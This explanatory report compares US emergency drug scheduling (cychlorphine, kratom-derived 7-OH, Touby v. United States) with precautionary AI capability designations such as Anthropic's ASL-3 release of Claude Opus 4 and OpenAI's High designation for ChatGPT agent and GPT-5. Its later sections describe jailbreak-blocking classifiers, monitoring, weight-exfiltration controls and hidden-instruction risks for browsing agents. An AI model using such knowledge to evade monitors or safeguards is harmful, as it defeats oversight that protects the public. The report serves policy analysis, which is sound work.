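# Provisional risk classification: emergency drug scheduling and precautionary AI capability designations

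## Classifying a risk before the evidence is in

Provisional classification means placing something in a risk category before the evidence normally required is available, subject to later review. Drug agencies have done this for decades. Since 1984 the US government has been able to put a new substance under its strictest drug controls for a limited time, without the full scientific review that ordinary control requires. AI developers began doing something similar in 2025, when they applied stronger safeguards to some new models because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. The main reason to compare the two is that the drug practice has a long public record, while the AI practice has hardly any.

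Cychlorphine, a synthetic opioid, shows the problem on the drug side. The Center for Forensic Science Research and Education (CFSRE), a US laboratory that tracks new drugs, first detected it in mid-2024. By January 2026, the laboratory had found cychlorphine in blood from 25 fatal overdoses, and in 11 of those it was the only opioid present (CFSRE, 2026). Chris Thomas, who directs the forensic centre in Knox County, Tennessee, could not tell whether "it's a single batch and done with" or the start of something lasting (Forensic Magazine, *CFSRE, Tennessee See Rise of Opioid 10x Stronger then Fentanyl*, 2026). When the US Drug Enforcement Administration issued its fact sheet *N-Propionitrile Chlorphine* in May 2026, it cited studies in rodents and none in people, and no federal schedule listed the drug.

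METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI tested its deep research system without safeguards and judged it "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If a developer in that position builds a model that scores higher, its staff may be unable to show that the model would help a novice build a biological weapon, or to rule it out. A trial with novices could reduce the uncertainty, but the company would have to decide how to release the model before the results were in.

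Waiting to classify a drug or an AI model risks irreversible harm, but acting early may restrict something harmless or even useful. Much of the evidence arrives only after the decision, because overdose reports accumulate as a drug spreads and users of a released model find abilities that its testers missed.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive here is a provisional classification of something that full evidence would show does not belong in the category. A false negative is a failure to classify something that does.

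The cychlorphine case may include an example of the first error. On July 1, 2026, DEA gave notice that it intended to schedule cychlorphine and three chemical relatives. One of these, SR-17018, came out of research funded by the National Institutes of Health, and scientists have used it since 2017 to study whether an opioid can relieve pain without suppressing breathing. Filter's *Of Course 7-OH and Cychlorphine Fit Schedule I Criteria* (2026), an article hostile to the agency's approach, reports two US detections of SR-17018 and about 230 of cychlorphine, and describes SR-17018 as much less potent than fentanyl. Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), an advocacy group, petitioned DEA to drop the compound from the order. DEA went ahead in August, according to SSDP's *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026).

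SSDP also maintains that SR-17018 has not been implicated in any death. Filter's account implies that the compound was detected in at least one overdose. Both can be true, since finding a substance in someone's blood does not establish that it caused the harm. It is therefore unclear whether the listing is a false positive, and SSDP objects that the listing will obstruct the research that could settle the question.

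How much caution makes sense depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that a drug or AI capability is dangerous, *N* the harm from a false negative and *P* the harm from a false positive. Restricting it has the lower expected harm when *pN* is greater than (1 − *p*)*P*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *P*/(*P* + *N*). If missing a dangerous drug would be nineteen times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the break-even point is 5 percent, and an agency that waited until the drug was more likely than not to be dangerous would act far too late.

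Nobody has good values for *p* or *N*, least of all in AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give this kind of deep uncertainty about harms as one reason drug-style regulation may suit AI badly. Drug regulators mostly know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistical models for them.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. If an agency fails to control an opioid it should have, the drug will show up in toxicology laboratories, but needless control may leave little trace because fewer people go on to study the drug. With AI models, the pattern is probably closer to the reverse. Customers complain about needless refusals immediately, while a dangerous capability that testers missed could stay hidden until somebody uses it.

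### Drug schedules and who sets them

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the most restrictive, covers substances with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Heroin is in Schedule I, while fentanyl, which doctors use to manage pain, is in Schedule II.

Congress can schedule a drug by passing a law, but the executive branch usually does it. Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, describes a deliberate split in which the Department of Health and Human Services handles the scientific side and DEA, part of the Department of Justice, handles the rest. To schedule a drug permanently, they work through the eight-factor analysis, a full review of factors including the drug's pharmacology, history of abuse, risk to public health and potential to cause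 dependence.

In an emergency, DEA can schedule a drug temporarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), it then has to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. DEA notifies the health department, which can comment, but does not have to wait for a scientific evaluation. The placement lasts up to two years and can be extended by one year in some circumstances.

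Emergency scheduling can place a drug only in Schedule I, so the category that holds the drugs with the best-documented dangers also holds drugs that hardly anyone has studied. A Schedule I label therefore does not by itself show how much evidence supports it. Filter overstates this when it calls Schedule I "the category for the drugs we know nothing about", at least for cychlorphine, where DEA could cite animal studies and dozens of deaths.

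### Frontier models and safety frameworks

AI has no equivalent list. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed defining a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (a large model that can serve many different purposes) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The word "could" extends the definition to models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues included these models because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what a model can do until after building it.

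The closest thing to a schedule in AI is a safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities of its models to required safeguards. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's framework, as METR reproduces it, one threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is the ability to give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021.

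Both definitions depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available resources. A model that recites textbook virology gives little uplift if the person can get the textbook from a library. Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" is quantified, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether the same results show that a model meets the definition. It would then be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a classification had been a false positive.

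Safeguards come mainly in two forms. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model by controlling access and by changing the model itself.

In its framework, Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. A precautionary designation shifts the burden of proof. The developer treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and applies the stronger safeguards, until it can rule out that the model has done so.

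Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but some are now required by law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI rules in several jurisdictions and notes that California has required every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework since January 1, 2026. The companies still set their own thresholds.

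### Earlier comparisons with drug regulation

People who compare AI with drugs have nearly always meant medicines. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing in 2023 that AI needed a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and several licensing proposals have followed the same model. A federal advisory committee borrowed only the FDA's system for reporting adverse events.

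Carpenter and Ezell thought most of this discussion relied on vague metaphor, and they tried to work out what the metaphor implied. They identified the core of the FDA's method as what they call approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. This works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, can see that tests are taking place, and knows roughly what they should measure. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met those conditions, though they expected better testing methods to help.

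In emergency scheduling, the drug is already on the street, often from an unknown maker, and no company has submitted trial results. The agency has to piece the evidence together from police seizures and autopsies. A precautionary AI designation resembles FDA approval in that a known firm tests a known product, usually before release, but the decision rests on partial results and may need revising, as with an emergency order.

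Nobody appears to have published a comparison built on emergency scheduling. The closest work is the paper by Zhang and colleagues, who argue that safety frameworks could fill the prevention and monitoring phases of the emergency-response system China uses for natural disasters and epidemics. They focus on preparing for a catastrophe and spend little time on what happens when a precaution turns out to have been unnecessary.

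### Where the comparison is weak

The DEA does not sell cychlorphine, but an AI company that classifies its own model has a commercial interest in the result. A false positive delays the company's releases and irritates its customers, while most of the harm from a false negative would fall on other people, so one would expect companies to err toward leaving models unclassified. In a 2024 survey of 166 experts, reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest can distort how companies set and apply thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or otherwise, to stay below them.

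DEA, by contrast, plausibly has an incentive to schedule too readily, since a needless listing harms researchers and defendants, while the agency gets blamed for a deadly opioid it didn't schedule. A rule that sensibly restrains DEA could therefore do damage if applied to AI companies, which already have commercial reasons to avoid precautionary designations.

The consequences differ even more. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025), an emergency order on seven nitazene opioids, imposes administrative, civil and criminal sanctions on people who manufacture, distribute, import, study or possess them in breach of the Schedule I rules. A precautionary AI designation binds only the company that makes it. Someone caught with a Schedule I drug may go to prison, while a user whose question the model refuses loses an answer. A false positive in AI therefore does far less harm per person,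 though with a popular model it affects a great many people. Because the penalty is smaller, arguments against hasty drug scheduling apply less strongly to AI designations.

A drug compound also stays the same while regulators study it. Chemists at a Swiss company studied the first nitazenes as painkillers in the 1950s, and their findings about each compound still hold. Brorphine, a relative of cychlorphine, was the same compound when DEA temporarily scheduled it in 2021 and when it made the listing permanent in 2023. AI developers, however, retrain their models, connect them to new tools and replace them, sometimes within weeks, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. An emergency drug order allows two years for study, and many models would be obsolete by the end of that period.

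The last difference, between observed and forecast harm, is real but easy to overstate. Before DEA acted against cychlorphine, the drug had killed people, or had at least been in their blood when they died. DEA counted 44 fatal cases, and NABP's *ONDCP Warns of Cychlorphine Emergence in Illicit Drug Supply* (2026) reports that the White House drug policy office linked the drug to 55 deaths. To assess the risk of biological weapons, AI developers rely on proxies such as expert question sets and trials of how much a model helps novices.

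Yet drug agencies also forecast. Toxicologists had identified only five of the seven nitazenes covered by that order, in at least 37 cases in total, and DEA inferred that all seven were dangerous to humans from their similarity to drugs it had already controlled. In July 2026 it went further with MGM-16, a derivative of a compound in the kratom plant. Drug Policy Facts' *DEA Announces Its Intent to Place 7-OH and Three Related Substances* (2026) reports that the agency had found no consumer sales of MGM-16, only a vendor's page listing it for future sale, but proposed to schedule it so that manufacturers could not switch to it. DEA could at least reason from closely related products already on the market, whereas a developer judging whether its model would help a novice build a biological weapon has no comparable set of earlier cases.

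## How the United States schedules a drug in an emergency

DEA scheduled MGM-16 under a power that Congress added to the Controlled Substances Act in 1984. Until then the agency could control a new drug only through the ordinary procedure, which typically took six to twelve months from the time law enforcement identified the drug. Underground chemists could alter a controlled drug's molecule slightly, so that the schedules no longer covered it, and sell the resulting "designer drug" until the government scheduled it too. The Supreme Court gave this account in *Touby v. United States* (1991), which tested whether Congress could delegate the emergency power.

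The ordinary procedure is slow partly because DEA does not control all of it. Under *21 USC 811*, the Attorney General, who has delegated the work to DEA's Administrator, must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation. HHS's scientific and medical findings bind DEA, and if HHS recommends against control, DEA may not schedule the drug. Otherwise, DEA must then make a formal rule and offer an opportunity for a hearing, and people can challenge the final rule in court. Subsection (h), the emergency power, lets DEA skip the evaluation and the hearing, and it bars courts from reviewing the order.

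### The eight factors

All eight factors apply to permanent scheduling, and the label "emergency" marks the three that suffice for a temporary order:

1. how prone the drug is to abuse, in itself or compared with other drugs
2. what studies have shown about its effects on the body
3. how much researchers know about it more generally
4. how people have abused it in the past and do so now (emergency)
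5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious the abuse is (emergency)
6. what risk, if any, it poses to public health (emergency)
7. how likely it is to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control

The three emergency factors mostly concern what people are doing with the drug and what happens to them. DEA has to consider actual abuse, diversion from legitimate channels, and clandestine manufacture, importation or distribution, and much of that information comes from police, poison centres and toxicology laboratories. It does not have to analyse pharmacology or dependence, which can take years to study properly. In practice, DEA may still consider pharmacology as part of the public health risk, particularly when a drug has so few users that there is little abuse to describe.

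### From notice to order

DEA begins by writing to HHS. It must also publish a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating its grounds. It cannot issue the order until at least 30 days after both steps. A typical notice, published on June 24, 2026 (DEA, 2026), named the opioid O-desmethyltramadol and its isomers, esters, ethers and salts, so that a seller could not escape control by offering a trivially different form. The notice cited subsection (h) and gave July 24 as the earliest date for an order.

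DEA often takes longer than 30 days to issue an order after publishing the notice. The O-desmethyltramadol order came on August 12, seven weeks after the notice, according to DEA's online list of regulatory notices (DEA, 2026). Cychlorphine and its three relatives took eight weeks. DEA published the notice for bromazolam, a sedative, in December 2025 and the order thirteen weeks later (DEA, 2026).

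DEA must consider any reply HHS sends during the wait, but HHS cannot veto the order as it could in an ordinary case. The reply is usually most useful for establishing whether anyone has FDA approval to sell the drug or permission to test it in people. The emergency power is not intended for drugs that already have FDA approval, since doctors may be prescribing them.

DEA must then find that temporary control is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Section 811 does not define an imminent hazard. It sets no minimum number of deaths or seizures and no period within which the harm must be likely to occur, so the finding depends largely on DEA's judgment about the three factors.

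The order normally takes effect on the day DEA publishes it and lasts up to two years. From that day, the drug counts as a Schedule I substance for nearly all purposes. Making, selling or possessing it outside approved research becomes a federal crime, and a laboratory that already holds a sample needs the right registration to keep working with it. The order applies equally to traffickers and to customers who bought the drug legally the day before, although prosecutors may treat them differently.

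### Why only Schedule I

Confining emergency orders to Schedule I makes some sense, because the Act reserves Schedules II to V for drugs with accepted medical uses, and a new street drug seldom has one. But Schedule I also requires a high potential for abuse. A new drug with no accepted medical use and only a modest potential for abuse does not really fit any of the five schedules, and in an emergency DEA can only put it in Schedule I, the strictest, or leave it unscheduled.

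The same section of the law also provides for temporary control in schedules less restrictive than Schedule I. If a treaty on psychotropic drugs obliges the United States to control a substance and the ordinary procedure will not finish in time, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order placing it in Schedule IV or V, whichever is more suitable for meeting the minimum obligation. Congress most likely chose Schedule I for emergencies because it had in mind designer versions of heroin-like drugs and stimulants, for which a mild category would have seemed absurd.

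### What the courts can review

A single sentence of the statute bars judicial review, and *Touby* determined how much that sentence covers. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had been convicted of making Euphoria, a stimulant that DEA had temporarily scheduled. They argued that only Congress can create crimes and that it had unconstitutionally delegated that power to the Attorney General.

The Supreme Court has long let Congress delegate authority if it gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Toubys argued that Congress must give stricter guidance when it delegates the power to create crimes. The justices unanimously ruled against them without deciding whether a stricter test applied, because they thought subsection (h) would pass one. It requires the Attorney General to find an imminent hazard, consider the three factors, publish a notice, wait 30 days and take HHS's views into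 account. The Court added that he must also make the findings Schedule I requires, including that the drug has no accepted medical use.

The Toubys also objected that the official who defined the crime prosecuted it too. The Court replied that the separation of powers concerns how the Constitution divides authority among the three branches, not how Congress distributes it within a single branch.

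DEA now takes a looser view of its obligations than the Court did. In a footnote to its August 2026 order on MGM-16 and two related compounds, DEA maintained that subsection (h) does not require it to consider whether a drug has an accepted medical use. This made no difference to the order, because DEA said it had no evidence of such a use for any of the three compounds. It could matter for a drug that some doctors or researchers consider promising, because the Court relied on the finding about medical use as one of the limits on the Attorney General's discretion.

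The Court held that the bar on judicial review mainly postpones it. Once DEA has made a listing permanent, people can challenge it in the usual way. Someone facing criminal charges can also challenge the temporary order as a defence. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote separately that he considered this second route essential to the law's constitutionality. It is little help to a shopkeeper who wants to know whether a product is legal, because she would have to risk prison to use it.

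### A kratom compound in 2026

Kratom is a tree from Southeast Asia whose leaves people have traditionally consumed as a medicine and in religious practice. Its most-studied compounds are mitragynine, which is fairly plentiful in the leaf, and 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), which occurs only in traces. Both act on the same brain receptor as opioids. Manufacturers can convert mitragynine into 7-OH, and by 2025 gas stations and smoke shops across the country were selling 7-OH tablets, gummies and drinks.

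According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026), which summarizes the National Institute on Drug Abuse's conclusions, researchers have found that 7-OH can slow breathing, which is how opioid overdoses kill, and that the overdose drug naloxone reverses this effect. They have not found the same for kratom leaf or mitragynine. The DEA had tried to schedule both mitragynine and 7-OH in 2016 but withdrew after receiving many comments, so this time it needed a way to control concentrated 7-OH without banning the plant.

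In July 2025 HHS recommended scheduling certain 7-OH products. That December DEA wrote to HHS about three more compounds that chemists had made from those found naturally in kratom: mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), MGM-15 and MGM-16. HHS replied on January 20, 2026 that it had no objection and that nobody had FDA approval to sell any of the three or permission to test them in people. DEA finished its three-factor analysis of them in May.

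On July 1, DEA (2026) announced two notices of intent, which appeared in the Federal Register on July 6. One covered 7-OH above a threshold, and the other the three related compounds in any amount. DEA described the effects of these products as "highly unpredictable" and said commercial products often contained more 7-OH than the plant does. Each notice gave August 5 as the earliest date for an order.

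DEA issued the order on the three related compounds on August 26, to run until August 26, 2028. It did not issue one on 7-OH.

### Objections to the threshold

Subsection (h) obliges DEA to consider comments from HHS but not from the public. DEA also takes the position, as the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development reports, that a temporary order is not a "rule" and so does not need the public comment period that federal law requires for most regulations. (On its own website, DEA lists the later kratom notices under "Proposed Rule".)

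HHS invited comments on 7-OH anyway, but only on the proposed threshold, such as whether people had further scientific data on it. The comment period opened in July and closed on July 31. After someone asked for more time, HHS reopened it from August 26 until September 10. HHS's extension notice, *Temporary Placement of 7-Hydroxymitragynine Above a Specified Threshold in Schedule I* (2026), stated that the agency was not seeking views on permanent scheduling or on whether kratom products were safe or useful. Arguments that 7-OH did not belong in Schedule I were also out of scope. HHS said it would pass the comments to the Attorney General.

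The best-documented objection came from the American Kratom Association (2026), which campaigns for access to kratom and had welcomed the July notices. The association had spent years warning officials about high-potency 7-OH, and it supported DEA's plan to control 7-OH along with what it called the "follow-on products". But the August order on those products had no threshold, so it could make ordinary kratom leaf a Schedule I substance if the leaf contained even a trace of MGPI. The threshold for 7-OH was supposed to prevent that result. In August the association sued to stop DEA from applying the order to plant products with incidental traces.

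The bar on judicial review is an obstacle to such a suit, and *Touby* does not remove it, because the Court preserved an immediate challenge only for people facing prosecution. The government changed course before the suit led to a ruling on the order.

On October 9 the Justice Department announced two new notices based on revised advice from HHS. Diaz (2026) reports in *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* that HHS had found more evidence that MGPI may occur in trace amounts in some kratom products, though it conceded that the science "is still evolving". HHS now recommended a threshold for MGPI and a new one for 7-OH. DEA published the notices on October 14 and left the August controls in force in the meantime.

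It is unclear how much the comments or the lawsuit influenced this. HHS attributed the change to the evidence and to the need to separate enriched products from botanical ones, which the association had also requested. DEA had rejected a comparable request in August, when it scheduled SR-17018 over SSDP's objections. One difference is that HHS revised its own advice on kratom, and HHS is the only outside party whose comments DEA must consider.

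### The new thresholds

The December order uses the revised figures, which the news site EconoTimes (2026) details. A product falls under the order if it exceeds the concentration limit or fails the ratio test.

| | July proposal | December order |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds counted | 7-OH | 7-OH and MGPI, alone or added together |
| Limit for plant material | 0.05 percent of dry weight | 1 mg per gram (0.1 percent) |
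| Limit for extracts, edibles and pills | 0.05 percent, or 1 mg in the whole article | 1 mg per gram if solid, 1 mg per millilitre if liquid |
| Ratio test | none | covered if there is less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH and MGPI |

The July proposal treated processed products oddly, because its 1 mg limit applied to the whole article regardless of size. For example, a 50-gram snack bar made with kratom leaf might contain 200 mg of mitragynine and 1.5 mg of natural 7-OH. At 0.003 percent 7-OH, the bar is far below the July concentration limit, but it would have been in Schedule I because it contains more than 1 mg in total. The December order does not cover it, because it has 0.03 mg of 7-OH per gram and 133 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH.

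But a limit on concentration alone would be easy to evade. A manufacturer could dissolve 30 mg of synthetic 7-OH in a 60-millilitre drink, giving 0.5 mg per millilitre, half the December limit. The ratio test prevents this because the drink would need at least 3,000 mg of mitragynine to pass, and a product made from synthetic 7-OH is likely to contain little or none. In effect, the ratio test serves the same purpose as the old 1 mg limit, but it depends on whether a product's chemistry resembles the plant's rather than on package size.

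Under the new test, the order may still cover some unadulterated kratom. DEA says natural 7-OH generally makes up less than 2 percent of the plant's alkaloids, the family of compounds that includes mitragynine. If 7-OH made up 1.5 percent of the alkaloids in a batch of leaf, the ratio of mitragynine to 7-OH could be no higher than about 66 to 1, even if all the other alkaloids were mitragynine, and the order would cover the batch. Most leaf probably contains much less 7-OH than that. But 7-OH is made from mitragynine, and sellers whose products are close to the limit will have to test them to know whether the order applies.

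HHS chose the thresholds at which Schedule I applies to distinguish one kind of product from another. It did not derive them from a dose at which 7-OH starts to cause harm, so a product below them may still be unsafe.

### The December order

DEA filed the order on December 4, and HHS (2026) announced it the next day along with a companion order on MGM-15 and MGM-16. DEA's December 4 order is due to take effect on December 9, when the Federal Register publishes it. *Trump officials issue ban on synthetic kratom, spare plant favored by industry* (Perrone, 2026) describes the outcome as a temporary ban on several kratom-derived chemicals that leaves products made from the original plant on sale.

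To support the finding of imminent hazard, DEA cited 169 reports of adverse events that the FDA had received between 2023 and October 2026. The FDA classed 154 of them as serious, and 21 involved a death, although the reports do not establish that 7-OH alone was responsible in each case. Poison centres also recorded 901 exposures to 7-OH in the first half of 2026, compared with 593 in all of 2025.

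The Justice Department says people had at least 30 days to clear their stock and apply for registration. Companies and laboratories that already hold a DEA registration get another 30 days to make their labels, inventories and records comply. The department has not announced a grace period for anyone else, so a customer who buys a packet of strong 7-OH tablets on December 8 could be illegally possessing a Schedule I drug on December 9.

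The August order placed MGPI in Schedule I in any quantity, so for fifteen weeks, from August 26 to December 9, a shop selling plain kratom leaf with a trace of it may have been unknowingly breaking federal law. From December 9, only MGPI above the thresholds is covered. For leaf with natural traces, this is a partial retreat by DEA, of the kind the association had sued for. The new order runs until December 9, 2028, so the two years start again for concentrated MGPI, and temporary control will last about three and a half months longer than DEA first announced. MGM-15 and MGM-16, which have no threshold, keep their original end date in August 2028. EconoTimes notes that the documents do not fully explain how the old and new controls fit together.

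The emergency order on 7-OH will take effect nearly seventeen months after HHS's first recommendation, longer than the six to twelve months that Congress considered too slow in 1984. The statutory wait accounts for only 30 days of that, or 60 counting the second notice. Much of the rest was spent deciding where to draw the line between a concentrated drug and a plant that contains it, a problem that does not arise when DEA schedules a purely synthetic opioid like cychlorphine.

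## How AI companies designate a model as a precaution

Each AI company writes its own thresholds and procedure, and can change them. The companies have no counterpart to subsection (h). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research group GovAI. Anthropic has since revised the framework eight times.

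### From test results to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as the newest version on December 2, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, the current form of the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, covers known types of weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. The other two thresholds cover AI that could sabotage the organizations relying on it, and AI that can automate research, especially AI research.

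Before a release, Anthropic's staff test several versions of the model saved during training. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safeguards, because refusals may hide what the model can do. Staff combine automated tests with trials with human participants and reports from outside specialists, then compare the results with the thresholds.

No single test score can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the tests are only proxies. Anthropic's earliest policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If staff could not do so, the stronger safeguards applied. This rule led to precautionary designations.

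At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They approve the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months, and the deployment plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose most of the board. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

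The public usually learns of a designation from the system card, a document on the model's testing and safeguards that the company publishes when it releases the model.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made the first of these designations in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and every earlier Claude model had run under level 2 (ASL-2). When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it found the model sufficiently far below the weapons threshold but warned that later models might not be. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

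That model was Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests. Some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. The company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and released Opus 4 under it. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

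By its own account of the policy, Anthropic had less freedom in this decision than its description of a proactive choice suggests. A model needed the higher standard if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. When staff could not make that determination for Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer release it under ASL-2 and had to either use ASL-3 or hold the model back.

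Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, did not quite cover this situation. It allowed deployment if a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if the model had passed one and the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Opus 4 fell between these cases, and Anthropic treated it as if it had passed a threshold. Anthropic also had to confirm that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4, and firmly concluded that it did not.

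The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan prompts and answers as they appear and block a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic's staff first sorted possible uses into those to prohibit, those to allow, and those that might be acceptable but related to weapons. They then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

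Anthropic's classifiers were aimed mostly at universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's restrictions. Anthropic reasoned that building a weapon takes a long series of exchanges, so an attacker would need a method that kept working. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Slower monitors checked conversations afterwards, and outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. When a new jailbreak appeared, staff aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. Organizations that passed a vetting process could get exemptions.

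Anthropic put in more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One required two people to authorize access to the weights. A less common one limited how fast data could leave the systems where the weights were stored. Because the weights are a very large file, copying them out under this limit would take a thief a long time, giving the company more chance to notice.

These safeguards had a gap that outsiders could not see. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the biology classifiers had not covered its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For most of the ASL-3 designation's first year, the safeguards therefore covered less than the designation stated.

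### The dispute over earlier commitments

Anthropic changed its policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Opus 4, and critics accused it of weakening commitments that were about to apply.

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, which had meant having ASL-4 evaluations ready before it had an ASL-3 model. It argued that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision added a threshold above the one in question for Opus 4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. Staff therefore had a definition to compare Opus 4 with when they ruled out ASL-4, but they no longer had to decide in advance which tests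 would count, a requirement that had made it harder to choose the tests after seeing the model.

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require Anthropic to protect the model's weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give them one. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

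The point about numbers is not very convincing, because one thief who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards at once. A better reason is that so few employees could steal the weights. Still, the timing gives reason for suspicion. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic, even if it was right about the threat, made the change because it could not otherwise meet the standard by the release date.

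Critics also complained that Anthropic had made the changes quietly. Anthropic explains both changes in the current policy's changelog. On its website, however, it calls the security change a "minor revision", and in its summary of the March update it describes the new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced.

An AI company both writes the standard and decides whether its model meets it. DEA could not have changed the three factors before scheduling cychlorphine, because only Congress can do that.

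### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI followed on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it reaches the threshold for helping novices. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this threshold but would treat the launch as High.

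OpenAI's reasoning differed somewhat from Anthropic's. Its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and the new one was a little better. Each recent improvement looked minor, but the company thought that several together could add up to crossing the threshold. Considering them together guards against a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it. If each new model is only slightly more capable than an acceptable predecessor, testers might never find a reason to stop.

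The designation covered biology and chemistry, although OpenAI focused on biological tests and used them as the indicator for both. The designation did not cover cybersecurity because the model scored below High in that area.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that could help with a biological weapon, and it monitored conversations in two stages. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether the flagged content was dangerous enough to block. The company could also ban users who repeatedly tried to get such content. Other restrictions at launch, such as turning off ChatGPT's memory, addressed the separate danger that a website might contain hidden instructions for the agent.

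Three weeks later, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in the same domain, again without definitive evidence, and used the same kind of safeguards. This precaution affected many more people, because GPT-5 went to ChatGPT users in general, while ChatGPT agent had been for paying subscribers.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now thinks that promise could backfire, because if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

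The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company expects to meet some of the recommendations whatever its competitors do, including those for known chemical and biological weapons, but it does not promise this for all of them. It commits to delaying a highly capable model only when it has a clear lead or when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, though it may pause in other cases. GovAI's analysts thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow in practice. They left open whether the change would do good overall, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

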